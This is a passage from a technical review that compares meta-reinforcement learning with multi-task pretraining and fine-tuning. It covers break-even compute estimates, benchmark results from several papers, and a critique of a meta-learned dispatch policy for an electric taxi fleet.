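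The strongest reason to meta-train is that it replaces some of the steps on the new task, which may need a real robot or a real person, with steps that usually take place in a simulator. If one step of the new task counts as $c$ simulated steps, the break-even number of new tasks is $M/\big(c(S-A)\big)$. With $c=1{,}000$, it falls from 15 kitchens to 0.015, so a single new task justifies all the meta-training.

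CEC's ten minutes of fine-tuning is equivalent to 500,000 games of the length that people played in Zhang and colleagues' study. They paid each participant $11 for six games, a tutorial and some questionnaires. At that rate, 500,000 games would cost more than $900,000. Fine-tuning for a new kitchen is practical only because the agent practises with a copy of itself in simulation. The Hanabi agents needed millions of games to adjust to new partners, so they could never have done it with people.

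Gradient steps are a poor unit for $A$ for a related reason. One step may use a handful of episodes or thousands, so knowing that the merging policy on the simulated highway needed only about ten steps doesn't tell us how much data it used.

### Meta-learning or broad pretraining

A low $A$ doesn't show that the outer loop was necessary. An agent trained on many tasks without meta-learning may fine-tune just as quickly, and training it is usually simpler and takes less compute.

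Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three single-agent benchmarks. They compared multi-task training followed by fine-tuning against the gradient-based Reptile and the memory-based PEARL and RL². Each benchmark included only two of these three meta-learners, because not every method suited every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks | Result |
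|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | Up to 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | Multi-task training did best, then Reptile; RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, tasks for a robot arm | 10 | 1 new task, in each of five splits | Multi-task training and Reptile about equal; both well ahead of PEARL |
| Atari games | Up to 10 | 5 new games | Training from scratch was competitive with everything |

On Coinrun, agents trained for 100 million steps and then fine-tuned for 2 million steps on each new level. Fine-tuning worked better as the number of training levels grew, and it clearly beat training from scratch. But a designer who only wanted to match the score from 2 million steps of training from scratch would save at most 2 million steps per level, and so would need at least 50 new levels to make up for the pretraining steps.

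On Atari, fine-tuning the Reptile agent beat training from scratch on Assault but did worse on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider. PEARL began each new game at about the same level as the other pretrained agents and then failed to improve, which suggests that its useful knowledge came from the variety of its training games. Mandi and colleagues concluded that when test tasks are truly different from the training tasks, pretraining with fine-tuning does at least as well as meta-learning. They note that ten training tasks may be too few for any method to adapt well.

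But their tests put methods that adapt from memory at a disadvantage. In all three benchmarks, no two tasks look alike, so an agent can identify its task from a single observation. Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL failed because it never had to learn to infer the task from experience. The memory-based methods also had to rely on what they had learned in training, while the others could take gradient steps throughout.

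An agent can see a new map, but it has to discover a new partner's conventions. In the door game, a partner that always goes left looks the same as one that always goes right until it moves. Only meta-training favours an initial policy that picks each door equally often, from which a memoryless agent can match either partner after one gradient step. Mandi and colleagues' result therefore probably applies better to new maps than to new partners.

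The difference also shrinks when the pretrained agent has a memory. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes algorithm distillation, in which a network trains on other agents' complete learning records and then improves from its own recent experience on held-out tasks. The review argues that ordinary sequence training still differs from explicit meta-learning, because the training tasks and objective determine what kind of adaptation the network learns. CEC, plain self-play on many tasks with a recurrent network, falls between ordinary sequence training and explicit meta-learning.

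More recent single-agent results suggest that whether meta-training beats fine-tuning depends on the adaptation budget. *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation* (2026) compares networks pretrained by imitation on many control tasks with networks meta-trained to adapt. On a simulated running robot, meta-training was better when data and compute for the new task were scarce, but ordinary fine-tuning caught up and ended with the lowest error. On two tasks where the pretrained network was already accurate, including flying a small drone, the meta-trained versions did worse than fine-tuning the last layers. When the drone's goal moved outside the training region, full fine-tuning and full meta-training both did well.

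An advantage from learning to adapt can last much longer, though. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) presents ULEE, which pretrains an agent to adapt to goals generated by the training process itself. In the paper's tests on 2,048 environments, fine-tuning this agent beat training from scratch for budgets of up to a billion steps. It also beat DIAYN, which pretrains varied behaviours without a reward and soon lost its own lead over training from scratch. Neither baseline had trained on many rewarded tasks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of learning to adapt from that of broad task experience. ULEE's agent was also a better starting point for further meta-learning, for up to 5 billion steps, so pretraining can be a way to reduce $M$ as well as an alternative to it.

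There is less evidence from multi-agent settings. *MARL-GPT* (2026) describes a single network pretrained on several multi-agent games. In StarCraft battles, fine-tuning this network on a new map took less data and fewer steps than training from scratch. In a simulated football game, it also adapted to new tasks faster than an agent trained from scratch, although that agent used a smaller network. Broad pretraining can therefore save data in multi-agent games, but the comparison did not include a meta-learned agent.

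No multi-agent study appears to have compared meta-learning with multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Lin and colleagues came closest when they compared their language-model agent with one that had ordinary training on the same five games, but the test games were single-player and neither agent was then fine-tuned.

### A fleet of electric taxis

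Applied studies often claim savings without this comparison. *Few-Shot Learning for Dynamic Operations of Automated Electric Taxi Fleets* (Li, Tang and He, 2026) is a detailed example. It studies taxi fleets, where a policy for sending cars to passengers and chargers may stop working well when the city adds charging stations, and training a new policy after every change is slow.

The simulation has 1,100 driverless taxis in 11 zones of Chengdu and uses travel patterns from real ride-hailing data. Each simulated day runs from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m., with about 15,000 orders. Every 15 minutes, a central agent sets targets for the whole city, and one agent per zone decides how many cars should pick up passengers, move elsewhere or charge. Fixed rules then assign individual cars. The zone agents adapt using both a PEARL-style encoder that summarises recent experience and a starting point meta-trained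 to adapt in ten gradient steps.

Each task places charging stations in five of 11 zones, which gives 462 possible layouts. Li and colleagues kept 47 of these out of training and validation for the test, but the test layouts differed only slightly from those used in training. Moving one station turns any layout into one of 30 others, and about 80 per cent of all layouts were in the training set, so a typical test layout had about 24 training layouts that differed from it by a single station. The main test also kept the same city, fleet and pattern of demand.

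Li and colleagues ran meta-training for 5,000 epochs, then ran what they call few-shot learning for 1,000 epochs on each test layout. If an epoch includes at least one simulated day, adapting to one change used at least 1,000 days, or nearly three years, of simulated operation. They write in their introduction that the method can adapt without updating its parameters, but their test procedure includes gradient steps for both the zone agents and the central agent.

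The four baselines had the same 1,000 epochs. One was a set of simple rules. Two were trained from scratch, one with a single controller and the other with the same hierarchy of agents. The fourth also used the hierarchy, but was trained on one layout and then trained further on the others. The meta-trained agents started higher, improved faster and finished higher than all four, and their results varied less between layouts.

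Every learning method used the same number of epochs on the new layout, so the result shows a better score but doesn't measure any saving. Applying the break-even formula would require choosing a target score and counting the epochs each method needs to reach it. A rough bound is still possible. Meta-training used ten layouts per epoch, or 50,000 layout-epochs in total. If a layout-epoch takes about as much compute as an epoch of training from scratch, and 1,000 epochs from scratch are enough for one layout, meta-training would save compute only after at least 50 layouts, even if adaptation took no compute. For an operator in one city, that means at least 50 changes to the charging network.

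Li and colleagues also varied conditions that were fixed during meta-training. The table shows the share of orders served by the meta-trained agents and by the same hierarchy trained from scratch.

| Condition | Meta-trained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 charging points per station | About 91%, rising to over 95% | About 70% throughout |
| 3 to 7 stations | Over 92% | Below 75% |
| 20 per cent more orders | Over 86% | About 64% |

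These are better tests of transfer than the 47 layouts, because every training layout had five stations. The gaps are large, but the baseline may be weak. Its share of orders barely changed when the number of charging points more than doubled, which suggests it had not learned to use them. The learning curves for these tests also cover only the first 200 epochs, when an agent trained from scratch is at its greatest disadvantage.

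None of the four agents was trained on many layouts without meta-learning and then fine-tuned, though that is the baseline most likely to explain the result. The agent that transferred from a single layout is a poor substitute because its success depends on how closely that layout resembles the new one, as Li and colleagues point out. *Meta Learning Based Adaptive Cooperative Perception in Nonstationary Vehicular Networks* (2024), which simulates vehicles in a network whose workload changes, has the same weakness. Meta-learning adapted fastest there, followed by transfer from one other task and then training from scratch.

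Li and colleagues argue that a single policy trained on many layouts tends to learn cautious, average behaviour that suits none of them. This can happen when a policy can't tell its tasks apart, as with the memoryless agent in the door game. But the taxi agents receive the positions and capacities of the charging stations as input, so one policy could learn to act differently in each layout without any adaptation. In this respect the taxi problem resembles Mandi and colleagues' benchmarks, where pretraining did as well as meta-learning. To find out how much of the gain needed meta-learning, one could train the same network on the same 370 or so layouts without the inner loop, then give it the same 1,000 epochs on each test layout.
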